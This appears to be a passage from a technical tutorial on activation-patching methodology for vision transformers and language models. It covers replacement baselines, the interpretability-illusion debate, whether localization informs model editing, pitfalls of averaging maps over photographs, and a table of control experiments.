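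A real activation from a random image isn't necessarily a gentle replacement. If one of the vector's numbers has variance $\sigma^2$ across images, replacing it with the average changes it by $\sigma^2$ in mean square. Replacing it with the value from an independent image changes it by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x'-x)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2,$$

so the typical change is $\sqrt 2$ times as large. In the smallest MambaVision, outputs from random images did significantly more damage than averages in seven of twelve layers, and significantly less in none.

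To test how much of such damage comes only from the size of the change, Kousar and Zia applied their shuffled changes to DeiT-Small one layer at a time. In five of twelve layers, the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled change, by up to 4.2 points, so what the model lost there mattered beyond the size of the disturbance. But in the first layer, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real ablation by only 1.4. Shuffling can put large values in dimensions where values are normally small, so the control can do damage of its own.

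High-norm tokens are a special case because they receive so much attention. Suppose that in one head of a ViT-B/32, a position gives 0.51 of its attention to a high-norm token and 0.01 to each of the other 49 positions. A researcher replaces the high-norm token with one that the head scores the same as the others. Every position now gets 0.02, so the values from the 49 untouched positions count twice as much as before. The same happens wherever a head gave much of its attention to the high-norm token.

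A high-norm token from another photograph is therefore a better replacement, but the positions of these tokens vary between photographs. So it makes sense to look for edited pairs in which the same background square has a high norm in both versions.

### Swapping one direction instead of a whole vector

Sanghavi's experiment replaced a single direction. Such swaps promise more detail than whole-vector swaps, but they carry a risk that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that has three hidden values and simply copies its input:

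$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\mapsto\; y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

The first hidden value varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third does the work. Now swap along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the two values that do nothing, with source input 5 and target input 1. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to

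$$(1,0,1) + \frac{5-1}{2}\,(1,1,0) = (3,2,1),$$

and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap works perfectly, although the direction leaves out the only value that normally carries the signal. The variation in the first value has activated the second, which never moves in an ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the other person's name. Swapping the entire hidden state of one MLP increased the model's lead for the right name (the logit difference) by 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. Swapping one learned direction within that state reduced the lead by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero.

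Many such directions can exist. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions can't affect the output. The MLPs in a ViT-Base are the same size.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third hidden value corresponds to the direction $(0,0,1)$, and the part of it that can affect the output is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. By their calculation, swapping along this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so even the value the network uses to produce its output would count as an illusion.

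That figure depends on the length of the vector. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as is usual for such swaps, brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss even larger. But the test then can't distinguish this direction from the illusory one, which also gives 5 after rescaling (and 2.6 without it). The toy network has only one output, so the effective part of every direction points the same way. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between good and bad directions artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange their roles.

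The disagreement about GPT-2 is harder to settle. Wu and colleagues point out that the learned direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a component important if it removes almost half of the model's lead, because three like it would reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", since the effect is a real property of the network's representations. It is real, but a map of where a ViT holds class information is meant to describe ordinary runs, and an effect that depends on a normally inactive direction is poor evidence of what happens in them.

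Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a vector is the sum of orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the toy network the sum is exact. With inputs 1 and 5, swapping along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ raises the output by 4, along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ lowers it by 4, and along $(0,0,1)$ raises it by 4. The total is 4, the effect of swapping the whole vector. In practice, if swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, swapping the rest must have an effect of the opposite sign.

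Training that rewards a large effect tends to select such directions. In six language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 combinations of layer and text region where swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect. In 4,300 of them, a direction learned in the standard way did have a significant positive effect. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole-state swap beside that of every learned direction, and treating any effect beyond the swap's as a product of the training objective. Sanghavi's directions are less prone to this problem because the probes were trained to predict distance, not to change an output.

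### A good place to look isn't always a good place to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer that a map shows to matter for an answer is also a good place to change that answer. They located 652 facts in the language model GPT-J with Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, then rewrote each fact at different layers with ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix.

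The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. The first figure is less informative than it sounds, because most of the variation probably reflects ROME's failure at the last tested layer. It scored above 96% on average at every other tested layer. But tracing didn't predict success within single layers either. The correlation was near zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6.

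Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing by requiring the edit to restore the true answer from a noisy prompt. Tracing results now predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. Hase and colleagues continue to consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information. Makelov and colleagues suggest that edits can work in layers other than those tracing identifies because a small change to an MLP's weights can use a normally inactive direction, whether or not that layer stores the fact.

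*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) notes that few studies have tried to edit vision models, and it trains a method to choose where to edit instead of using a patching map. Researchers could test a map directly by patching a set of misclassified photographs, editing the model at each block in turn, and checking within each block whether the map predicts which edits succeed.

Hufe and colleagues improved their models by switching off heads they had located, but they also used accuracy to choose the heads. Their success therefore doesn't show that location alone is a good guide to which heads to switch off.

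### Averaging over photographs

Maps of single photographs are noisy, so researchers average them. Suppose the object covers 5 of 49 cells and lies somewhere different in every photograph, and that each token on it scores 0.4 while all others score 0. Averaging cell by cell then gives every cell about 0.04, and no position seems to matter. If photographers tend to put the object in the middle, the average map has a bright centre that reflects how they frame their photographs.

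Grouping the squares by an object mask avoids this. The researcher should average each group within a photograph first and then across photographs, or photographs with large objects will dominate the object's average. Squares on the object's edge need their own group because they show both object and background.

A group average can still hide a single important token. If one of 40 background tokens scores 0.8 and the others score 0, the background's average is 0.02. Averaging could easily hide high-norm tokens this way, so the highest score in each group is worth reporting too.

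Averaging can also make an abrupt handover to CLS look gradual. In every photograph, the recovery from restoring CLS might jump from 0 to 1 at a single block, with the jump coming after block 7 in a fifth of the photographs, after block 8 in another fifth, and so on up to block 11. The average would then rise in even steps of 0.2. Plotting a few dozen individual curves would reveal the jumps.

### Controls worth running

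Researchers can catch most of these errors by repeating the experiment with one thing changed. For example, Dai and colleagues replaced the matching clean source at block 0 with the clean version of an unrelated puzzle. The share of corrected failures fell from 96% to 0%, so the recovery depended on the matching puzzle's content, not on clean vectors in general.

| Control | How to run it on the goldfish pair | Error it rules out |
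|---|---|---|
| Unrelated source image | Insert vectors from a photograph of a third class | Any foreign vector would have raised the goldfish score |
| Same-class source | Insert vectors from another goldfish photograph into the clean run; the answer should hold | Mixing two images did the damage, not the loss of class information |
| Matched random positions | Swap equally many tokens elsewhere, with similar norms | The effect only reflects how many vectors changed, or how large they were |
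| Layer windows | Swap the same attention or MLP outputs in several neighbouring blocks at once | A layer looks unimportant because its neighbours supply the same information |
| Second corruption | Replace the fish with another object instead of removing it | The map reflects one way of damaging the image, or a spare route that the damage opened |
| Second readout | Train a new head on the average of the final patch tokens and leave the rest of the model unchanged | A late rise of CLS that the original head guarantees passes for a finding |
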